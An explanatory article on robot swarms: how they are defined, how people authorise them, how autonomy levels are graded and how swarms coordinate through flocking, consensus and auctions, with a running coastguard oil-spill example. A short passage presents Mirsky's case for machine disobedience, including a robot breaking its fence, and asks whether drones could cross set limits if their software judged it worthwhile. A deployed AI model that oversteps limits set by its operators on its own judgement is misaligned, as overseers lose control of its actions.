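# Autonomous Robot Swarms and Human Command

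## What a robot swarm is and what it means to authorise one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another, so that a person can direct the group instead of each member. The robots may fly, drive, sail or dive. Researchers took the idea from ants, fish and birds, which build nests or evade predators without any one animal giving orders. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas and overwhelm air defences, while civil agencies want them to map floods, watch wildfires and track pollution. All of these users have to decide how much of the swarm's behaviour a person must approve, and when.

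Specialists do not agree on an exact definition of a robot swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) propose defining swarms broadly as multi-robot systems in which the robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Some of the experts they cite accept a swarm of two robots, while others require at least 40. The robots may be identical or carry different sensors and tools, and they may exchange information by radio or by observing one another, as fish in a school do.

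Roboticists usually define a swarm more strictly. Under the criteria in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), each robot acts autonomously, senses and communicates only locally, and cooperates on a shared task without access to a central controller or global information. The group's behaviour is mostly emergent, meaning that it arises from interactions among the robots and is not written into any single robot's program.

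Vega and Nowzari (2025) express the core of this mathematically in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. Here pᵢ is the observable state of robot i (such as its position), ṗᵢ is the rate of change of that state, uᵢ is the robot's control action and t is time. In a group without feedback, ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t), so each robot's motion depends only on its own state, its own action and time. In a swarm, ṗᵢ = fᵢ(P, uᵢ, t), where P represents the states of all the robots together, so moving one robot affects how the others move.

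One worked example is six dots travelling evenly round a circle. The dots could be seats on a merry-go-round, six loose objects carried by the same current, or six robots with a crude forward sensor, each turning one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it does not. All three can trace the same circle, but only the robots form a swarm. Someone watching a video of a hundred drones in formation therefore cannot tell whether they are a swarm without knowing how the drones are controlled.

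### Groups that only look like swarms

In a remotely piloted fleet, people steer the aircraft. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) mentions a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy that the media called a swarm, although it was a coordinated strike by several remotely controlled aircraft. The distinction between a fleet and a swarm is less clear when one application sends commands to many drones at once. This requires fewer pilots, but the drones still do not coordinate with one another.

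Drone light shows are the most familiar example of something that looks like a swarm but isn't one. An external computer commanded each of the 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, and according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli the drones had no decision-making autonomy. Drones in some shows sense their neighbours well enough to avoid collisions, which is a limited form of mutual awareness. Vega and Nowzari find that engineers tend to call a drone show a swarm because it produces the right pattern, while biologists object because of how the pattern is produced. A flock of starlings passes Vega and Nowzari's own checklist, but a drone show fails because its drones have no agency and take their directions from outside.

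A salvo is a set of weapons that people launch together and that then fly independently. The drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria were a salvo because, according to Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?*, they followed preset GPS coordinates and could neither cooperate nor leave their paths. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russian bomber bases, is harder to classify. Operators piloted the drones remotely, and if the signal lagged or failed, onboard software took over and matched the camera image against stored images of bombers. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* counts a mass launch as a swarm once the drones can identify targets and are not continuously steered. That threshold measures each drone's independence, so twenty missiles that each find a target without detecting or communicating with one another would pass it, even though they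 are a salvo.

Many commercial products fail the definition because a central computer runs them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in the United Arab Emirates, says the "swarm" robots attracting most investment are fleets in warehouses and other logistics sites, with one computer coordinating the whole operation. The institute develops swarms itself and has an interest in making this distinction, but robotics researchers describe the market similarly. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, wrote that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They attribute this to, among other things, low-cost research robots with noisy sensors, the difficulty of verifying group behaviour, and an industry view that centralised systems are more practical. The institute, writing in 2026, says that true swarms have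 begun to reach the field, though it accepts that practical ones may include some central control.

Kegeleirs and Birattari would allow that too. They think a strict definition has held the field back, because researchers simplify their experiments just to keep the label. They also think a swarm can use central components where they help without losing its distributed character. This looser definition suits any discussion of command, because Vega and Nowzari's ban on external control, taken literally, would exclude every group that obeys an order mid-mission. They concede that this condition is hard to define precisely.

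*Defining the Swarm* (Haider and Schmidt, 2022), by two officers at a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, suggests defining a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective, whatever produces the coordination. This definition suits a crew defending a ship, because the crew sees only what is coming at it. It is much less useful for establishing who authorised what, since that depends on which decisions people made and which they left to the machines.

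### Five functions that can be autonomous separately

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe any robot as a machine that senses, decides and acts. For a group under human command it helps to divide the work a little more finely:

- **Moving:** steering, keeping a course and avoiding obstacles.
- **Coordinating:** settling which robot goes where and who fills a gap.
- **Sensing:** gathering data and interpreting it.
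- **Choosing an action:** settling what to do about what the sensors have found.
- **Carrying it out:** releasing, spraying, cutting or firing.

Autonomy is the ability to perform a stated function without human input while doing so. A description of a swarm as "autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it names the function, and the numbered scales engineers use to grade autonomy can hide this omission.

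A group can move and coordinate fully autonomously while a person still makes the decisions about action. In a military example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a human operator chooses a target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it. The swarm then works out which members should carry out the attack, using parameters such as distance and payload, and no person draws their route. A Spiderweb drone that lost its signal, by contrast, could match its target and strike without a person steering it or any coordination with other drones. Sophisticated coordination is therefore a poor guide to how much force a machine can use on its own.

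The separation has a weak point at sensing. If a group examines three hundred objects and reports three, the person who chooses among the three depends on a selection the machines have already made.

### Three scopes of authorisation, and the loop

Authorisation is a decision by a responsible person that permits an action. It can cover one act ("drop that buoy"), a class of acts ("drop a buoy on anything that meets this description") or a whole mission. Authorising a mission goes with mission-level command, in which a person sets the goal, area, time and limits, and the machines choose the steps. War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* contrasts this with piloting each vehicle remotely, and attributes its appeal to letting one person control several vehicles at once.

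Authorisation tends to be wider in scope for large groups. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a short companion to the longer study, argues that direct control of every unit would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so human involvement has to focus on the swarm as a whole. Much of the control then comes from limits on area and time, which don't steer individual robots but restrict where and for how long the swarm can act.

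A second set of terms describes a person's role while the machine acts. With a human *in the loop*, the machine may act only after a person approves the particular action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and no person can approve or stop the particular action in time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the first two in much the same way, but describes the third as humans being altogether absent from the process.

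That goes too far for most machines. Reitinger's *Warfare* discusses a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, selects and engages any moving object within a set location. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the verbs "select" and "engage". Nobody approves the individual shots, but the commander decided that the gun should be there and can switch it off. Whether the commander is on the loop or out of it depends on whether anyone is watching and whether the switch is quick enough to prevent the next shot.

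The terms also mean little unless the writer specifies which action the loop covers. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a radar contact as hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the contact and calculates an intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The Technology Innovation Institute, a developer, adds to the confusion by applying "man-in-the-loop" to a person who supervises the robots without controlling every action, which would usually be called on the loop.

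Scope is how much a decision covered, whereas the loop describes what a person can still do at the moment of a given act. A person who approves each act is in the loop by definition. After approval of a class or a mission, the person may be on the loop or out of it, depending on the radio link and the time available.

### Twenty drones and an oil slick

Suppose a tanker has leaked somewhere off a 40-kilometre stretch of coast and the coastguard sends twenty drones to find the slick. According to the trade publication DRONELIFE (2021), spill responders use drones with video to view the surroundings, thermal cameras to find hot spots and spectral sensors to map the extent of the oil. Drones flown separately need several operators and a lot of analysis afterwards to merge their data, whereas a swarm could share data during the flight. In this example, each drone also carries a marker buoy and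 a small tank of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil but can harm sea life.

The coastguard could give each drone a fixed two-kilometre strip, but as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* points out, if a drone with a fixed segment fails, that segment stays unmapped. If the drones can reorganise themselves, the other nineteen each extend their strips to about 2.1 kilometres and close the gap. No person approves that change, and few coastguard officers would want to have to approve it. Which decisions the officers do make depends on the scope of the approval.

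| Function | Approval per act | Approval per class | Approval per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Group | Group | Group |
| Coordinating | Group | Group | Group |
| Sensing | Group reports each suspected patch | Group tests each patch against the officer's rule | Group judges what counts as oil |
| Choosing an action | Officer, patch by patch | Officer writes the rule for buoys and decides on spraying; group applies the rule | Group, inside the officer's limits |
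| Carrying it out | Group, after the officer's word each time | Group drops buoys unprompted and waits for permission to spray | Group |

Suppose the drones find thirty suspicious patches. Under approval per act, the officer looks at a set of images for each patch and decides whether to mark it, spray it or leave it alone. At two minutes per patch, this takes an hour, and the oil keeps drifting during that time.

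Under approval per class, the officer has authorised the swarm in advance to mark, before dusk, any patch between the harbour and the lighthouse that is longer than fifty metres and that two drones identify as oil. The swarm then places marker buoys without asking again. Spraying is outside the class, so the officer decides each request to spray.

Under approval per mission, the officer sets the goal (find the slick and treat it) and the limits: stay within five kilometres of the shore, keep the spray a kilometre away from the oyster beds, use no more than 200 litres in total and return by dusk. The swarm chooses which patches to treat, in what order and with which drones. If the radio link is good, the officer is on the loop, able to watch and call off a drone before it sprays. If the drones go behind a headland that blocks the signal, the officer is out of the loop, even though the same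 approval is still in force.

### Two meanings of "without human authorisation"

If a drone behind that headland sprays the seventeenth patch, a newspaper could fairly report that it acted without human authorisation, because nobody approved that particular act. But readers could wrongly take this to mean that nobody approved anything, when the officer had approved the mission and its limits.

Almost all real cases are of the first kind. Someone set the coordinates for the drones in Syria, and someone switches on a sentry gun. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli identify human direction as one difference between robot and animal swarms, and the Australian Army Research Centre also says that people define the goals of robotic swarms, whether for single robots or for the whole group. A case of the second kind would require a group to launch itself without orders or an intruder to take it over, although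 the intruder would still be a person giving orders, if not a responsible one.

An investigator's questions should depend on which meaning of "authorise" applies. If nobody approved the particular act, the investigator should ask whether the officer who approved the mission understood what the drones might do under that approval, and whether the limits were tight enough. Suppose the seventeenth patch turns out to be a harmless algal bloom. Spraying it was a mistake, but the mission's approval covered it, and responsibility lies with the officer who set the terms and the people who built and tested the oil sensor. If the drone had sprayed the oyster beds instead, it would have broken a limit the officer set, and the mission's approval would not cover that act.

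## How degrees of autonomy are graded

Engineers have graded machine autonomy with numbers since the 1970s, and the best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that did the job alone, so engineers gave computers part of the control over remotely operated arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. Their original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it to something like this:

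| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
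| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether it tells the person |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts regardless of the person |

At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises. It begins to act at level 5, but only if the person approves, which puts the person "in the loop". At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person objects, an arrangement known as "on the loop". Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

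### Separate grades for separate functions

A drone can collect and sort images without help but leave every decision to its operator, so no single level in the table describes the whole drone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If an operator had to approve each act, the coastguard drones would score low on choosing an action and high on the other three.

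Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose each grade by first considering its effect on the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A high grade for analysis might therefore suit a machine that should have a low grade for making decisions.

The 2000 paper also reprinted the ten levels, under a title that many later users have overlooked. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives that title in *Automation in Aviation* as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". In that form, the levels grade only one of the four functions, and applying them to a whole aircraft or swarm goes well beyond what the title covers. The four-function scheme also has no place for coordination among machines. It was developed for people working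 with automation, but the robots in a swarm also work with one another.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, separates three dimensions of autonomy in his book *Army of None* (2018): the task the machine performs, the person's relation to the machine during that task, and the sophistication of the machine's decisions. A machine can score high on one dimension and low on another. A landmine needs no person once armed, but it can detect only that something has set it off. A chess program makes far more sophisticated decisions, but its task cannot hurt anyone.

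Sheridan and Verplank's levels cover only the person's relation to the machine. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, point out that the levels specify who starts, stops or interrupts a behaviour and take for granted that the machine can perform it. They propose measuring capability directly. Imagine running a robot's program from every possible starting state up to a time limit, and collecting every sequence of states that could result. Goodrich and colleagues call this set the robot's behaviour potential, BP. The sequences that reach the goal in time make up its success potential, SP. If |·| stands for the size of a set, then

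Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Fulfilment is the share of the robot's possible runs that succeed without help. A thermostat attached to a strong enough air conditioner has a fulfilment of 1 for keeping a room cool, because it succeeds from any starting temperature. Its behaviour potential is tiny, since it can only switch the cooling on and off. A single number for "autonomy" would have to combine the thermostat's full independence at its task with its narrow range of behaviour.

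Fulfilment also depends on the surroundings. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a penalty for moving into a wall. When 60% of its moves went in an unintended direction, the best policy kept the robot near the start, because the narrow passages ahead made collisions too likely. Fulfilment was high when only 10% of moves went in an unintended direction and the robot had more time and a stronger incentive to pursue distant rewards. Similarly, a drone swarm that needs no help on a calm day may need a lot in a gale, even with the same software.

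### The case against numbered levels

The best-known official criticism of numbered levels is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a federal committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy as a design tool. It thought that the armed forces were using too little autonomy and that arguments over definitions were wasting time and money.

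The task force's main objection was that one machine can be at several levels at once. Some of its functions may need a person's approval while others run unattended, and the division can change between take-off, search and landing. A single level therefore can't describe the whole vehicle over a whole mission. The task force also found that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together.

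According to the task force, programme managers had turned the levels into development roadmaps, with each level a harder milestone than the last. Engineers then built the functions that each milestone required without checking whether operators could follow what the machine was doing or change its task when conditions changed. The armed forces had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The task force said the roadmaps were based on a misreading of Sheridan, who had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing the state of an interaction at a given moment.

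Sheridan agrees, writing in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020). He cited the US road safety regulator's categories for automated cars as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

As a replacement, the Defense Science Board proposed examining each design from three angles. Designers should ask what the machine does for each rank of user, from vehicle operator through team leader to mission commander, and how the division of work changes over the mission. They should also make trade-offs explicit, such as that between precise results in familiar situations and resilience in unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have replaced the numbers with diagrams. The "team design patterns" that van Tuijn describes show who holds each task and who controls it, so they can show a division of work that a number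 would leave out.

The task force also told commanders that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. *Autonomous Systems*, a collection Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, similarly treats autonomy as a capability that exists within organisations, policies and human control. This is true of missions, but it is less reassuring about individual acts, such as spraying by the drone behind the headland.

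Many defenders of levels study how people work with machines. To learn what happens to operators as a machine takes over more of a task, they need a way to measure how much it has taken over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports one such study, an experiment with a fast-changing control task. The level of automation affected how well people performed, how hard they had to work and how well they understood the situation.

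Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, still treats the level of autonomy as one of the choices a designer has to make. She considers this choice important because of what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and the less able they are to take over. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, concedes more to the critics. Wickens, who developed the 2000 scheme with two co-authors, was responding to David Kaber, a researcher who had questioned its usefulness in design. Wickens argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns.

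Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with Kaber. They accept that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems of real control rooms. It is therefore risky to apply laboratory findings about levels of automation to someone supervising a hundred drones.

Defenders and critics of autonomy levels are partly discussing different uses. A level is a reasonable variable in an experiment, because the researcher fixes the task and the moment. The Defense Science Board objected to using a level to specify a whole machine, and the defenders' evidence does little to answer that objection.

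### Groups, members and lost radio links

Swarms make the problem worse, because the group and its members can deserve very different grades. Suppose a cheap drone recognises an oil patch only half the time. If five such drones each look at the patch independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Each drone would score poorly if someone tested it alone, while the group hardly ever misses a patch. (The sum fails if the same glare off the water blinds all five.)

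In Goodrich and colleagues' measure, the success potential of a group can exceed that of its members. But adding robots can also reduce what a group achieves. In one foraging task they cite, robots that collect pucks and carry them to a home area get in one another's way. Multiplying one robot's grade by the number of robots therefore doesn't give a grade for the swarm.

A swarm can also have a lot of freedom when its members have little. A drone that only keeps its distance from its neighbours and matches their heading makes almost no decisions of its own. Yet if no person directs the group, the combined movements of such drones may determine which stretch of coast the swarm searches. The Defense Science Board's framework assigns planning and coordination between vehicles to the team leader, one rank above the vehicle operator. A swarm takes over much of the team leader's job, which a scale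 for single vehicles doesn't measure.

The grade can also change in flight. A swarm that asks permission before every action is at level 5 while its radio link works. If the link fails, the swarm follows instructions written before launch. The drones may fly home, an ability the Defense Science Board already considered proven in 2012, or they may keep searching and hold their requests until the link returns. They may also follow a rule that treats silence as consent. That rule is nominally level 6, but the swarm is effectively at level 7 or above because the officer can't send a veto.

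Onboard failures can shift decisions back towards people. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a design concept for automation that loses some of its ability during operation and has to consult a human. The two work in parallel, and the person may be thinking about goals while the machine works on plans. The degraded automation therefore has to translate its information into the terms the person is using and choose a suitable moment to interrupt, so it monitors the person as well as the task. This handover needs a working link, so a swarm that loses its radio along with its sensors cannot hand decisions to a person.

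### Newer scales

Drone makers have started to propose scales for swarms. One comes from Palladyne AI, an American company that sells swarm software. In a recent white paper, *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence*, the company's co-founders, Garagić and Wolff, complain that more than two dozen companies have recently used terms such as "autonomous swarm" for products whose abilities range from simple formation flight upwards. They propose a scale modelled on the car industry's, which runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver.

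On the Palladyne scale, a person flies a level 0 drone by hand. Level 1 adds stabilisation and level 2 adds routines such as following a preset route. A level 3 drone can avoid obstacles and change its route, but needs a person when conditions fall outside its programming. At level 4, drones can form what Palladyne calls a wolf pack, sharing out the area and covering for lost drones. At level 5, the pack also predicts what other people and vehicles will do and moves in advance. The company says its product can already do this.

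The complaint about loose terminology is fair, and the scale would at least distinguish a preset formation from drones that adjust to one another. But the paper describes swarming as a second dimension of capability, then folds it into the top two levels of a scale for single drones. That leaves no obvious place for a swarm of simple machines, which is what many roboticists mean by a swarm.

The human role is also vague at levels 4 and 5. Garagić and Wolff say that responsibility is the defining factor, yet at both levels people remain "on the loop" and may make the final go/no-go decision "as necessary or appropriate". A go/no-go decision before each action would put the person in the loop, and a commander needs to know whether anyone has to make it. The two levels differ mainly in prediction, which belongs to Scharre's dimension of sophistication. Garagić and Wolff's worked example, a convoy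 driving through a city, involves only reconnaissance, so it doesn't clarify whether a person must make the decision.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also adapts the car scale to artificial agents in general. At level 0, a factory arm repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. At level 3, the machine can decide when to return control, like a surgical robot that sutures a wound and calls the surgeon if it finds unexpected bleeding. At level 4, it works continuously by itself within constraints, and a person can override it. At level 5, it needs no oversight. Mirsky contrasts this with an earlier ten-level scale for robots by Beer and colleagues, which focuses on how sensing, planning and acting are divided between person and robot.

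Mirsky also describes what it would mean for a machine to disobey at each level, which most scales leave out. Mirsky favours some disobedience, like that of a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The example at level 4 is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to get explosives away from a fire. A coastguard officer would want to know whether the drones could cross the line around the oyster beds if their software judged it worthwhile, and two swarms at level 4 could differ on that point. Mirsky's scale does not specifically cover groups, however, so it would still need separate grades for the members and the swarm.

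### Two swarms, graded

A single overall level of autonomy can be badly misleading, as two imaginary swarms for treating oil spills show. Drones in the "asking swarm" organise themselves well but request permission before every spray. Drones in the "unasked swarm" fly crude preset lines and spray whatever their sensors flag. The grades below run from 0 to 3. At 0, people decide; at 1, the drones propose and a person approves; at 2, the drones go ahead unless a person vetoes in time; and at 3, the drones decide without asking.

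| Function | Asking swarm | Grade | Unasked swarm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Drones plan their own routes | 3 | Officer draws straight lines before launch | 0 |
| Coordinating | Drones redivide the coast if one fails | 3 | Drones propose swaps when a tank is empty; officer confirms | 1 |
| Sensing | Drones compare spectral readings to identify oil | 3 | Each drone applies one temperature threshold | 3 |
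| Choosing an action | Drones request permission for each spray | 1 | Drones spray anything they identify as oil | 3 |
| Carrying it out | Drones spray by themselves once approved | 3 | Drones spray by themselves | 3 |
| **Average** | | **2.6** | | **2.0** |

The asking swarm has the higher average grade, so it ranks as more autonomous even though it can't release dispersant without a person's consent. Using the lowest grade gives the same ranking (1 against 0), and using the highest gives a tie. On Palladyne's scale the asking swarm would probably reach level 4, while the unasked swarm, with its preset routes and fixed reactions, would fit best at level 2. A buyer who chose the lower-graded swarm to keep people in charge of spraying would get the one that sprays without consent.

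Weighting the functions can correct the ranking. If the other four functions each have a weight of 1, choosing an action needs a weight above 2.5 for the swarm that acts without asking to rank as more autonomous. But someone has to pick that weight, and the right one depends on what the swarm is carrying. For drones that only take photographs, choosing an action might deserve no extra weight.

Both swarms are graded 3 for sensing, although the quality of their sensing differs. The swarm that asks a person before spraying checks several readings, while the swarm that does not ask may mistake a patch of warm water for oil. They receive the same grade because it is based on who makes the judgement, not on how good the judgement is. The swarm with the weaker sensor is also the one in which no person reviews the result before spraying starts.

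Suppose the swarm that must ask before spraying also has a rule that lets it spray if the officer hasn't answered within ten minutes. If the radio fails, the swarm's grade for choosing an action rises from 1 to 3 after ten minutes. Its average grade rises only from 2.6 to 3.0, even though the officer has lost the one decision the design reserved for a person.

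## How robots coordinate without a central controller

When one of the coastguard's twenty drones fails, a computer on the coastguard ship could choose which of the others will cover the gap, or the drones could choose among themselves. The method used affects how much radio traffic the swarm needs, how fast it reacts and how it behaves when a drone or a radio link fails.

Paul Scharre's article in War on the Rocks distinguishes four ways to coordinate a swarm. Under central control, every robot reports to one planner, which assigns the tasks. In a hierarchy, squad leaders direct small groups of robots and take orders from a higher level. In coordination by consensus, the robots exchange messages and settle on an answer by vote or auction. In emergent coordination, each robot reacts to what it observes the others doing, as birds do in a flock, or to changes the others have made to their surroundings,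 as termites do when they build a mound.

| Arrangement | Communication load | Speed | When a robot or link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | High, because all reports and orders pass through one planner | Finds a good plan quickly, but robots wait for orders | The planner can reassign a lost robot's work. A robot without a link gets no new orders, and losing the planner stops all replanning |
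| Hierarchy | High, though squad leaders can handle some traffic locally | Plans quickly, and squads can react by themselves | Losing a squad leader strands that squad unless another robot takes over |
| Consensus | Low, with short messages between neighbours | Needs several rounds of messages | The rest carry on, but a broken link can split the group into parts that reach different answers |
| Emergent coordination | No direct messages needed | Each robot reacts at once, but a good overall result may take many repetitions | There is no link to jam. A lost robot leaves a gap that its neighbours may or may not fill |

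The table's third column combines speed of planning with speed of reaction. Scharre expects central or hierarchical planning to reach a good plan sooner, and decentralised groups to react sooner to their immediate surroundings. A coastguard officer might want a central planner to divide the coast before launch, but would not want a drone to wait for the planner's permission to dodge a helicopter.

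Decentralised swarms are harder to disable. Scharre points out that they have no central controller for an attacker to capture, so nobody can cripple or hijack the whole swarm at once, although an attacker could still take over some members. The drawback is that a commander can't necessarily tell in advance what a particular robot will do.

Swarm coordination can require little communication. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023), each drone in a flight of 100 broadcast a status message of about 100 bytes ten times a second. A drone that received every message would handle 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 bytes a second, which ordinary Wi-Fi can carry. Because the transmitters were weak, each drone mostly received messages from its neighbours, so its load would not keep growing with the swarm. A central planner for 5,000 such drones would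 receive 5 million bytes a second in status messages alone.

Decentralised groups have more trouble noticing that a member has gone. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) points out that a drone sends no message when it crashes, so any plan that relies on an initial count of the swarm is out of date after the next loss. The paper tests a remedy in simulation, based on ants' scent trails, which evaporate unless other ants renew them. A drone's claim to a position similarly fades unless the drone keeps renewing it, and once the claim has faded, another drone can fill the gap.

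Gaps stay open for longer if claims fade slowly, but if they fade quickly, the swarm may count a drone as lost when it has only flown behind a headland, and two drones may then treat the same patch of oil.

A swarm can also combine arrangements. Scharre suggests that the best swarms would use bandwidth when they have it and fall back on decentralised decisions when they don't. A swarm can use different arrangements for different decisions, too. For example, a person might set the strategy, a central program might assign areas to squads, and the robots in each squad might keep apart by reacting to what they see.

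### Flocking from three rules

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, an American computer graphics researcher, showed that simulated birds could flock by following three rules. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, list them as collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centring:

- **Collision avoidance:** move away from neighbours that are too close.
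- **Velocity matching:** adjust speed and heading towards those of nearby neighbours.
- **Flock centring:** move towards the average position of nearby neighbours.

None of these rules describes a flock, so the flocking is emergent.

On a real drone, each rule produces a velocity, and the drone tries to fly at the sum of them. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, use a simple formula for collision avoidance. If a neighbour is at a distance r that is less than a chosen limit r₀, the drone adds a velocity of

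v = p(r₀ − r)

directly away from it, where p sets the strength of the response. With r₀ at 20 metres and p at 0.5 per second, a neighbour 14 metres away adds 3 metres per second, and a neighbour 20 metres away adds nothing.

Velocity matching is harder because drones can't brake instantly. Vásárhelyi and colleagues limited the difference in velocity between two drones to what they could remove in the distance available. A drone that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance r can lose roughly √(2ar) of speed. At 2 metres per second squared, that allows a difference of 6 metres per second over 9 metres, but only 4 metres per second over 4 metres. Fast drones therefore start adjusting to one another from further away.

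Engineers often drop one of Reynolds's rules. Vásárhelyi and colleagues left out flock centring and kept their drones together with virtual walls round the flying area. Choi, Ko and colleagues left out velocity matching. In their swarm only one drone has the destination, and the others can't identify that leader. If the followers matched the average heading of all their neighbours, they would respond too weakly when the leader turned and might lose it.

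Flocking keeps robots together without collisions, but it doesn't give them a common answer to a question such as where to meet.

### Agreeing on a value

A consensus algorithm is a rule by which robots reach a shared value by repeatedly adjusting to their neighbours' values. The simplest version is

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is the value robot i holds at step t. The sum runs over its neighbours j, the robots with which it exchanges messages, and ε (epsilon) sets how far robot i moves its value towards theirs at each step.

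Suppose three drones have to choose a meeting point along the coast. Their initial proposals are 2, 6 and 13 kilometres from the harbour. The drones form a line, so the middle one can talk to both of the others, but the outer two are out of each other's range. With ε = 0.3, one step gives:

- Drone 1: 2 + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 3.2
- Drone 2: 6 + 0.3 × [(2 − 6) + (13 − 6)] = 6.9
- Drone 3: 13 + 0.3 × (6 − 13) = 10.9

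The three values still add up to 21, because in each exchange one drone gains what the other loses. If the drones end up with the same value, it must be 21 ÷ 3 = 7, the average of their proposals. A second step gives 4.31, 6.99 and 9.7, and after ten steps all three values are within 0.16 of 7. No drone calculates the average or needs to know how many drones there are.

Two conditions guarantee this result when messages travel both ways. The network must be connected, so that a chain of links joins every robot to every other. The step size ε must also be small enough, and any positive value below 1/d is safe, where d is the largest number of neighbours any robot has. The middle drone has two neighbours, so any positive value below 0.5 works (the exact limit for this line is two-thirds). With ε = 0.7, the middle drone's value would go from 6 to 8.1, then 5.79, then 8.33, and the swings would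 keep growing.

The drones still converge even if their links work at different times, as long as the links that work at some point during a limited period would together connect the whole group, and this keeps happening.

Suppose a headland cuts the link between drones 2 and 3 after the first step. Drones 1 and 2 hold 3.2 and 6.9, so they settle on 5.05. Drone 3 has no neighbour left to adjust to and stays at 10.9. Drones 1 and 2 then fly to a meeting point almost six kilometres from where drone 3 is waiting.

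Drones 1 and 2 cannot tell from their values that anything went wrong, because the values stop changing just as they would if all three drones had agreed. An officer who wants all three to agree before any of them sprays therefore needs a separate check on how many took part. If the link comes back before the drones have acted on their values, they still converge on the correct average of 7, because the three values still add up to 21.

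A message lost in only one direction has a more lasting effect. Suppose that in the first step drone 3 hears drone 2, but drone 2 doesn't hear drone 3. Drone 2 then moves to 6 + 0.3 × (2 − 6) = 4.8 instead of 6.9. The three positions now add up to 18.9 instead of 21, so the drones will meet at 6.3 kilometres instead of 7, even if every later message arrives.

### Sharing out jobs by auction

Robots can agree on a meeting point by averaging their proposals, but they can't assign jobs this way. If one drone proposes to search the harbour and another proposes the lighthouse, sending both to the midpoint would leave both places unsearched. Many swarms instead use auctions, in which robots bid for tasks and the highest bid wins.

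A central auctioneer would be a single point of failure, so Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, devised a way to run the auction without one. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Each robot builds a bundle, an ordered list of the tasks it wants. It keeps adding the task that would increase its own score most, provided that its bid beats every bid it has heard for that task. The bid is the amount by which the task would increase the score.
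2. The robots send their bids to their neighbours, which pass them on.
3. For each task, the robots keep the highest bid. A robot that loses a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it worked out those later bids on the assumption that it would be doing the lost task. It then fills its bundle again.

The auction ends when the bids stop changing.

For example, two robot boats have to collect water samples along a straight shore. Boat A is at kilometre 0 and boat B at kilometre 13. The sampling sites are at kilometres 2, 6 and 9. A sample scores 100 points, minus 5 for every kilometre the boat travels before collecting it. The officer then draws an exclusion zone round a seal colony between kilometres 3 and 5, and any boat passing the colony has to make a 4-kilometre detour.

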